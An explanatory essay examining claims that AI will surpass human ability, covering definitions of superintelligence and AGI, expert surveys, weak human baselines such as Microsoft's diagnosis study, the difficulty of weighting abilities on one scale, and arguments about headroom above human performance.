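# The claim that AI will surpass human ability in particular respects

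## What is claimed, and who believes it?

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly surpass people in virtually every intellectual field. By most accounts no such system exists yet, and researchers disagree about whether and when one will. The idea is sixty years old, but heads of large companies have recently begun to say that parts of it are already true. On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as "our smartest scientist". "Now it's mostly smarter than them", he said, according to Daily Sabah.

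Altman did not specify a task or a measure. Scientists answer technical questions, but they also pick problems, design experiments and decide which unexpected results to pursue. A system could outscore every living physicist on a written exam covering all of science and still be a poor judge of what to try next. "Mostly" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to most scientists, most tasks or most attempts. The only example on record from the same event is in mathematics. According to WAM's *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026), Altman said that AI systems had in recent months begun tackling problems that people had been unable to solve. He was more guarded about office work, claiming only that AI can do many parts of it.

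Altman had earlier made the claim as a forecast. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans, but we’ll be fine* (2025) recounts that in October 2025 he said he did not think his son, born that year, would be smarter than AI, and credited GPT-5 with "very small but real scientific breakthroughs". A year later he made the claim in the present tense, but still did not specify the respects in which AI is smarter. His company, OpenAI, sells the systems he was describing and announced two partnerships at the Abu Dhabi event.

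### The terms

A narrow system works in only one field. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as able as a typical human at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, sets the threshold at the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other and sometimes with people. "Superhuman" applies to a single task, so a program is superhuman at chess if it plays better than the best human player.

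In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* still uses that phrase to explain the subject. Good cared about such a machine chiefly because it could build better machines, since designing them is itself an intellectual activity.

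Most current writing follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tentatively applied the word to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify how such a mind works or whether it is conscious. Bostrom left consciousness out deliberately, saying in a passage reproduced in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) that his main concern is with causes and consequences and that he leaves the metaphysics of mind aside.

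The two definitions are close, but they would not cover exactly the same machines. Good's excludes any machine that the cleverest person still outperforms at even one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" means somebody has to decide which exceptions don't count. He also doesn't say whether "humans" means a typical person, the best individual or a whole profession working together, and the difference between an individual and a group is large. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined "would certainly count". It would, but a system could meet Good's definition by outperforming each person individually and still fall well short of what the world's biologists can do together.

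Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also had a different, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a separate definition. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump objects to the old name because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and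 Elon Musk have taken up similar language on calls with investors. An announcement from late 2026 that superintelligence has arrived may therefore refer to AI in general rather than to AI that surpasses humans.

### Three claims

People who say that AI will be smarter than humans may be saying any of the following.

(a) AI beats humans somewhere.

(b) AI will far exceed humans in the fields that matter most, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

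(c) AI will far exceed humans in virtually all fields.

Nobody disputes (a). Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that calculators already outperform us at arithmetic and chess programs beat us at chess. He also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi. None of this changed anyone's view of how humans compare with machines in general, because a machine built for arithmetic can do only arithmetic.

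The dispute is over (b) and (c). Claim (c) is the forecast that AI will meet Bostrom's definition. Claim (b) is weaker, but for many purposes it is the one that matters. A system that wrote dull novels and could not teach a child to read would not meet Bostrom's definition, but it would still change the world if it far surpassed every research team at designing drugs, weapons and computer chips, and every diplomat at getting its way. Claim (b) also depends on a judgement about which fields matter, so two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it satisfies (b).

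People often conflate the three in public argument. Altman's mathematical example is good evidence for (a) and, if the results hold up, for one part of (b). It supports his broader statement about scientists only if ability in mathematics carries over to laboratory work and to choosing problems, which would need separate evidence.

### Proponents and doubters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold (c) in its strongest form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect a machine that is much better than any human at predicting and steering the world in nearly every respect where human performance leaves room to improve. They argue that building one with methods like today's would kill everyone. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system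 smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields and running as millions of copies. Amodei thought such a system, which meets (b) and comes close to (c), could arrive as early as 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has said he expects AI to become more intelligent than people, probably within about twenty years.

Hinton also signed the 2025 statement of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. CBS News quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Signing the statement is limited evidence of belief, because someone who wants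 superintelligence prohibited must think it possible but need not think it likely or near.

The doubters hold different positions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to denying (b) outright. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people with tools are far harder for AI to outperform than people without them, and that few real tasks leave much room for AI to do better than people with tools. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that machines will one day surpass humans in every domain, but thinks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will not. Gary Marcus, a cognitive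 scientist, holds that such models fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data and that reliable general intelligence will need explicit symbolic reasoning as well.

LeCun and Marcus object to a method and to the dates people derive from it, so a better method would resolve their objections. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a more serious challenge to (b) because it applies whatever the method. It is about how far any system could outperform a well-equipped human team in the fields they discuss.

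Other doubts are about the present. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match people comprehensively, and cites multitasking as a skill at which people are still better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has put superintelligence one to ten years away. Mitchell's remark and Altman's, made two months later, could both be true even though they seem to conflict, because she was speaking of general capabilities and his example was hard mathematics.

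### What researchers say when asked

Surveys give some idea of how common these views are, if read with the exact wording of the questions in mind. In the best-known early survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that such a system will exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it is that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" will be built within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

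The second figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the median in that group was 90%. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI, the median was 50%. The medians in the other two groups were 55% and 60%. So leading AI researchers in 2013 thought superintelligence about as likely as not within a generation of human-level AI, and very unlikely (5%) within two years. "Most professions" is also a lower bar than Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

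AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field four times, uses a stricter question and a much larger pool. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A random subset of 282 respondents was asked to assume this will happen and estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. The medians were 10% and 60%. The thirty-year median was also 60% in the 2022 edition.

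The 60% is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so machines that only matched good professionals in every profession, at a thousandth of the cost, would qualify. Second, the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The 1,714 respondents who answered AI Impacts' question about timing gave that, in aggregate, an even chance of happening by 2047. Somebody who held both median views, and thought the 60% applied whenever the first such machine arrived, would have to put the chance of vastly better machines by 2077 at 30% or more. That is high for such an event, but far from a consensus that it will happen.

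There is also reason to doubt that these opinions are settled. AI Impacts asked other respondents nearly the same question, about when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the date for an even chance was 2116 rather than 2047. The next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a similar gap. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates from 1,580 usable answers were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for all occupations, and the researchers say they do not know why the gap is so wide. They add that the sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places from which AI Impacts draws its names. The answers also predate the systems that Altman was talking about.

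Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). The forecasts concern AGI, demandingly defined as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

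The same people gave much earlier dates for software. They were asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037. The experts' date is 20 years earlier than their date for all desk professions at once. Part of the gap will come from the stricter standard in the AGI question, but it suggests that forecasters think breadth is itself a hard problem, and that many could accept rapid progress in one of the fields under (b) while thinking (c) is decades away.

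A small Cybernews poll from October 2026 comes closest to showing how researchers judge current systems. The news site questioned 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results. The poll defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of respondents, or about six people, said it already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained human over a wide range of intellectual tasks; 22.3% said it is already here and 52.4% said it still needs a breakthrough. The researchers were given the same definition and could try many of the same systems, so some of their disagreement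 must be about how to describe what AI can do now.

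## What does it mean to be smarter than humans in some respect?

People who disagree about whether an AI system is smarter than humans are often making different comparisons. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort the test allows. Anyone who wants to check a claim of this kind has to fill in five blanks:

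- the tasks ("mathematics" could mean exam questions, open problems, or deciding which problems deserve ten years of work)
- the comparison group, which may be a typical person, an expert, the best individual, a team or a whole research field
- the measure, which may be the quality of the result, the speed, the reliability or the cost
- the tools and time that each side may use
- whether the average result counts or the worst one.

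Altman's remark about scientists fills in only the comparison group, and that only loosely.

Changing the comparison group alone can reverse a judgment about ability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is obviously good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with the best programs. The researchers conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much less bad than the rest.

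The same claim can be true or false depending on how several unstated details are filled in. One example is the claim that machines recognise objects in photographs better than people do. In 2015 a vision model beat the estimated human score at classifying objects, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes experiments from the same decade in which image classifiers consistently misclassified pictures that researchers had altered too slightly for people to notice.

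| Blank | Filled so that the claim is true | Filled so that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Sorting ordinary web photographs into 1,000 fixed categories | Naming the object in photographs altered to mislead the program |
| Comparison group | One researcher who had practised | Anyone with normal eyesight |
| Measure | Share of pictures with the right label among five guesses | Share of pictures named correctly |
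| Tools and time | Example pictures for each category, no time limit | No help, a few seconds |
| Average or worst case | Average | Worst case |

Average accuracy is enough for sorting holiday pictures, but the designer of a self-driving car has to consider the worst case, because strangers can put stickers on road signs that cause the car to misread them.

Reliability matters most in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and nothing catches them. A single good run is therefore weak evidence of reliability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), warns that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps.

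The definition of AGI can also have financial consequences. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This specifies a class of tasks, but not which humans the systems must outperform or what tools those humans may use. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology change when OpenAI reaches AGI, and under an October 2025 agreement, a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. Scientific American has questioned how the panel is supposed to decide.

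To test how much the definition of AGI matters, Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, including one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The evidence was inconclusive under the fifth, which is based on whether AI replaces paid labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more informative about the definitions than about today's systems.

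### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves by adding members or by organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A dog, for example, can't follow a proof no matter how much time it has.

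These forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective does better when the job splits into independent parts, such as screening ten thousand chemical compounds, though its members still have to spend effort communicating. A supermarket chain, which is also a collective, probably knows much more about preventing theft than any of its employees, but it built that knowledge into its procedures over months or years, and it reacts to a shoplifter no faster than the nearest employee does.

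It is an open question how much cleverer a group becomes as it grows. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think large groups of human-level AIs could become superhuman through numbers alone, but don't claim to know for which kinds of problem.

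Bostrom argues that the differences between these forms matter less in the long run. Each form has its own "direct reach", the tasks it can already do, but each could eventually build the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This assumes that the system can do the necessary research and gets the time and equipment for it. Claims about existing systems have to rest on direct reach. A program that takes ten seconds to answer a question that takes an expert an hour is superhuman in speed, but its answer may still be worse. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately from ability, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system approaches a problem.

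### How far above which humans?

"Levels of AGI", a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems from level 0 to level 5 by comparing their performance with that of groups of people. It also separates narrow systems from general ones. "Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion" (2024) reproduces the resulting grid. The examples below come from the original paper and predate the current generation of systems.

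| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
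| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. For translation from Japanese, the comparison is with people who can read Japanese. Burnell and colleagues also use percentiles, but they propose comparing against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A first-year medical student might be in the 99th percentile of that sample at reading X-rays, but would rank near the bottom of a group of radiologists. "99th percentile" can therefore describe very different abilities, even within one company's papers.

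Percentiles also show how a system ranks against humans, but not by how much it outperforms them. Level 5 covers everything above the best human, so it includes both a program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that no champion could ever draw against. Forecasts of superintelligence are mostly about abilities far beyond the best human's, and the grid does not distinguish between levels of ability in that range.

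Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence much more strictly. The system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It should also take at most a tenth of the time, and it must do this for virtually all tasks of human interest. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 working years, and the system would have to do better within one year.

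Restricting the humans to 2010 technology keeps the bar from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without that limit, humans could in the extreme case match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They decided against it because that bar might be far higher still and because readers might wrongly conclude that people would then have no role.

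They leave a wide gap between this bar and AGI. A system that performed at expert level in a broad range of fields, but above it in none, would fall in that gap, and they say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No person is an expert in more than a few fields, so such a system would have broader expertise than anyone alive.

The bar makes the forecast much clearer, but it can't be used as a test, because that would require employing 20,000 experts for a decade. Genewein and colleagues concede that a benchmark built on their definition would be completely impractical. The nearest substitute is to compare a system with the historical record. If it solved within months a string of problems that whole fields had worked on for decades, that would be good evidence, although real research fields are never as well coordinated as the hypothetical group of experts.

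### Weak human baselines

A human baseline is a comparison group's measured score and the conditions the group worked under. A weak baseline can make a system look superhuman when it has only beaten people working under a handicap. Microsoft's diagnosis system MAI-DxO, announced in June 2025 as a step on "the path to medical superintelligence", is an example.

The test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It imitates the way a doctor works through a case. The doctor or program starts with a short summary, asks questions and orders tests, each of which has a price, and then commits to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,397, or 85.5% in a version that spent $7,184. Experienced physicians diagnosed about 20% correctly, which is the basis for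 Microsoft's headline claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate.

The 21 physicians were generalists from the United States and Britain, most of them in primary care. Microsoft did not let them consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, saying it wanted to compare unaided ability. But a family doctor with a case unusual enough for a medical journal would normally look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO also runs a language model in several roles, including proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis, so the comparison was closer to one between a panel and a single doctor.

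OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 78.6% on the same benchmark when used on its own, at a cost of $7,850. So nearly all of the lead over the physicians came from the underlying model, and MAI-DxO mainly reduced the cost, by about 70%. The experiment supports the claim that such systems diagnose published puzzle cases much better than unaided generalists. It doesn't show that they are superhuman at diagnosis, because the best diagnosticians didn't take part and the physicians who did weren't working under normal conditions. Specialists with a library might also have scored below 80%, but the experiment didn't test them. It also didn't cover everyday complaints, where a program that is good at spotting rare diseases could do harm by diagnosing them in healthy people.

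Human baselines can also be unreliable because they come from small samples. The human error rate of about 5% that vision models passed in 2015 came from one researcher, who labelled 1,500 photographs for the organisers of the ImageNet contest. Another volunteer labelled a smaller set and got 12% wrong. If the organisers had used that volunteer's error rate as the baseline, models would have passed it in 2013.

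Burnell and colleagues have published guidance meant to prevent this. They recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The human sample should be large, the questions should be private so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. They would compare a system with the 99th percentile of the sample instead of its top scorer, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. That is a problem for any claim that a system is superhuman, because superhuman means better than the best human, and a sample of 21 doctors is unlikely to include the best doctor in the world.

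A comparison can be unfair even when both sides have the same tools. Banning textbooks handicaps a physician much more than a language model, because the model has absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training. But if every tool is allowed, some tests stop measuring what they were meant to. As Burnell and colleagues note, a test of historical knowledge no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. The right rule depends on the question. A psychologist comparing unaided abilities would ban the books, while a hospital choosing between a program and its present staff needs to know how the staff perform with everything they normally use. A study that reported both baselines would be useful to both.

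### Can abilities be added up?

A good human baseline is enough to determine whether an AI system or people are better at one task. Calling the system "smarter" without saying at what requires combining results from many tasks, and the conclusion can depend entirely on how they are combined.

Whether a machine is smarter than a human overall can depend on how much weight each ability gets. If a machine scores 95, 60 and 10 out of 100 in mathematics, writing and practical judgement, and a human scores 60, 60 and 95, then with equal weights the machine averages 55 and the human about 72, so the human is smarter. If mathematics instead has a weight of 0.7, writing 0.2 and practical judgement 0.1, the machine gets 66.5 + 12 + 1 = 79.5 and the human gets 42 + 12 + 9.5 = 63.5, so the machine is smarter. Because the two are equal in writing, the machine wins whenever mathematics has more than about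 2.4 times the weight of practical judgement. No fact about the machine or the human determines which weights are right.

One can also score a mind by its weakest field instead of averaging, in which case the human wins by 60 to 10 whatever the weights. That rule suits jobs in which one serious failure ruins everything, but it is a poor way to choose a mathematician. Giving every field equal weight is also a choice, although it looks neutral. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides intelligence into ten broad abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score.

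A machine that scores higher than the human in every field is ahead however the fields are weighted, and no other kind of comparison avoids the weighting problem. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this case. It requires a system to be far ahead in virtually all domains, so it hardly depends on a common scale. Claim (b), about the fields that matter most, still depends on someone choosing those fields.

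Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to fix the weights on principle. In 2007 they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a world with a built-in task. It returns an observation and a reward after each action, and a computer program could in principle simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Υ is in effect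 a weighted average of how well the agent does at every task that a computer could simulate.

Nobody can calculate this measure. Finding K(μ) means proving that no shorter program generates the same environment, but some shorter programs run for ever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell these apart from programs that are just slow. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum with a definite upper end, and do not apply it literally. The upper end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score and is itself incomputable.

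The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in, because the language affects a program's length. Changing the language shifts K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Even the most principled attempt to add up abilities therefore requires someone to choose what counts. In a 2015 paper with Jan Leike, Hutter himself concluded that this dependence on language makes the measure entirely subjective.

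### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this choice is always arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but some equally plausible formula will always give a very different answer.

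If a single underlying ability drove performance everywhere, one could answer this objection by measuring that ability, without choosing weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists. They say that IQ scores may correlate with wider abilities in people, but that this is a fact about one species. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests without the general competence that such a score would suggest in a person.

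They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work they build on, calls such systems "savants". In her view, chatbots already exceed people in so many ways that they would have to be "dumbed down" to match a normal human, but they also lack some abilities that normal adults have. She warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike first and superintelligent later may be caught off guard, because an AI could become dangerous or useful in important ways without resembling a person.

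Such an uneven profile is usually called "jagged", and it looks that way partly because humans are the reference. Burnell and colleagues plot a system's percentile among humans for each of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. The typical human is by definition at the 50th percentile on each, so the human profile looks flat and the machine's looks spiky. A chart with the machine as its reference would show humans as poor at arithmetic, very poor at memorising libraries and extremely good at picking up a cup. The choice of reference also affects how errors look. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence, and they think a program's bizarre mistakes don't prove that it lacks general intelligence either. For the same reason, they don't accept high scores on one test as evidence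 of broad ability.

Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, go further and argue that humans are not generally intelligent either. In their view, evolution fitted people to a narrow range of tasks, and people feel general because they can't see the abilities they lack. They also argue that no machine could be good at everything, citing the 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with limited energy would have almost none left for each task if it spread its effort over infinitely many. They would replace AGI as the goal of the field with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

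Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to an earlier version of the argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers brains general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time or memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

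The limits Goldfeder and colleagues describe are real, but they do little to weaken the claim that AI will surpass people. The theorem covers all possible problems, including countless patternless ones that nobody would ever want to solve. Bostrom's definition covers only domains of interest, which are far fewer and share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system can keep up with specialists if it contains specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. Their own measure still has the weighting problem, because someone must decide which new skills to test. They restrict these to tasks with "utility" but don't define the word.

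The position of Genewein and colleagues is compatible with much of this criticism. They accept that real systems may have jagged profiles and that two agents with similar Legg-Hutter scores may be good at quite different things. They only need the distance between AGI and superintelligence to be so large that the details of the weighting don't matter, and a system that met their bar on virtually all tasks would be ahead on any reasonable weighting. This reply works for the far end of the scale, but it doesn't help with a system that is far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, which is the case people are arguing about now.

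The evidence for a common scale is better when AI models are compared with each other. If abilities were unrelated, a model's score on one benchmark would not help predict its score on another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one factor, a combination of benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, uses the same regularity to place models on a single index. This method, which Genewein and colleagues call "benchmark stitching", can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch's 2025 analysis also found one main factor, along with a smaller one that separated models good at working as agents from models good at vision and mathematics.

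So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a common factor seem too strong for language models as a group. But the finding does not put humans on the same scale. Language models have similar designs and learn from similar text, and newer ones usually use more computing power, which tends to raise all their scores together. People do not fit that pattern. Someone who can't solve a single competition problem in mathematics may be excellent at calming a frightened patient or running a building site, and no model's mathematics score predicts that. This is the objection about IQ tests in reverse, since a factor that ranks language models need not rank people.

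Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. This doesn't follow from their argument about weights, because a mind can have very uneven abilities, with no non-arbitrary way to total them, and still outperform the best human even where it is weakest. Whether AI reaches that level depends partly on how much human performance can be improved on in each field.

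## Is there room above human ability?

An AI system can outperform people at a task only if the best human performance can be improved on. Headroom is the gap between that performance and the best one possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom in quality of play, because two careful players always draw and most children can learn to play that carefully. A superintelligence would draw against them too. It could play a billion games while they played one, so the game does have headroom in speed.

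Chess leaves a lot of room above human ability. A perfect way to play must exist, since the number of positions is finite, but nobody knows what it is. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, programmers have worked it out by starting from every possible checkmate and reasoning backwards. Their tables contain forced wins that take more than 500 moves, which no grandmaster could find at the board. In the full game, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600. The two scales match only roughly, because the programs earned their ratings mostly against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, so a rating gap of 700 would give the program about 98% of them.

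In 1980 nobody could have worked out the size of this gap by studying the world champion's games. Most important work today has the same problem, because no standard of perfect performance exists for tasks such as designing a drug or running a ministry. The belief that a machine could far surpass people at these tasks therefore rests on a general argument about where human abilities come from.

### The argument that humans are not the ceiling

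The argument has four premises.

1. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, whether or not those brains were good at science or engineering.
2. Energy, birth and working memory limit what a human brain can do, and these limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be.
3. Humans started a civilisation about as soon as any species was able to, so they are probably close to the minimum ability that it takes.
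4. Only small biological differences separate ordinary people from exceptional ones, yet the exceptional ones achieve far more.

The conclusion is that the best possible performance in most fields of interest is probably well above the human level, and that a machine without human biological limits could perform far better than humans. Even if all four premises are true, they make this conclusion only probable.

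The premise about natural selection is well supported. Modern science is roughly 400 years old, or some sixteen generations, which is too short a time for selection to have adapted brains to it. But brains that evolved for hunting, toolmaking and forming alliances can also do mathematics, so a lack of selection doesn't prove that people are bad at something. It does suggest where AI has more room to surpass them. People recognise a friend's face in a fraction of a second but need years of schooling to multiply three-digit numbers, although the multiplication takes a computer far fewer operations. There is probably more room above human ability in arithmetic and physics than in seeing and moving, which have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

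The biological limits on human intelligence are well documented, and Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) lists the main ones. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain needs so much energy that the body can't support many more brain cells. Nerve signals are slow, the channels that carry them are unreliable, and wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as the number of neurons rises. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply matters more than the width of her pelvis, but neither limits a data centre. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the gains from more intelligence should start to diminish at exactly the level these limits allow.

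A critic could answer that this would be no coincidence, because natural selection should have kept enlarging brains until extra intelligence was no longer worth its drawbacks. But for hunter-gatherers, that point comes when the need for more food and the more dangerous births reduce the number of surviving children by more than the extra intelligence raises it. A research laboratory wants discoveries and faces different drawbacks, so it will reach that point at a different level of intelligence.

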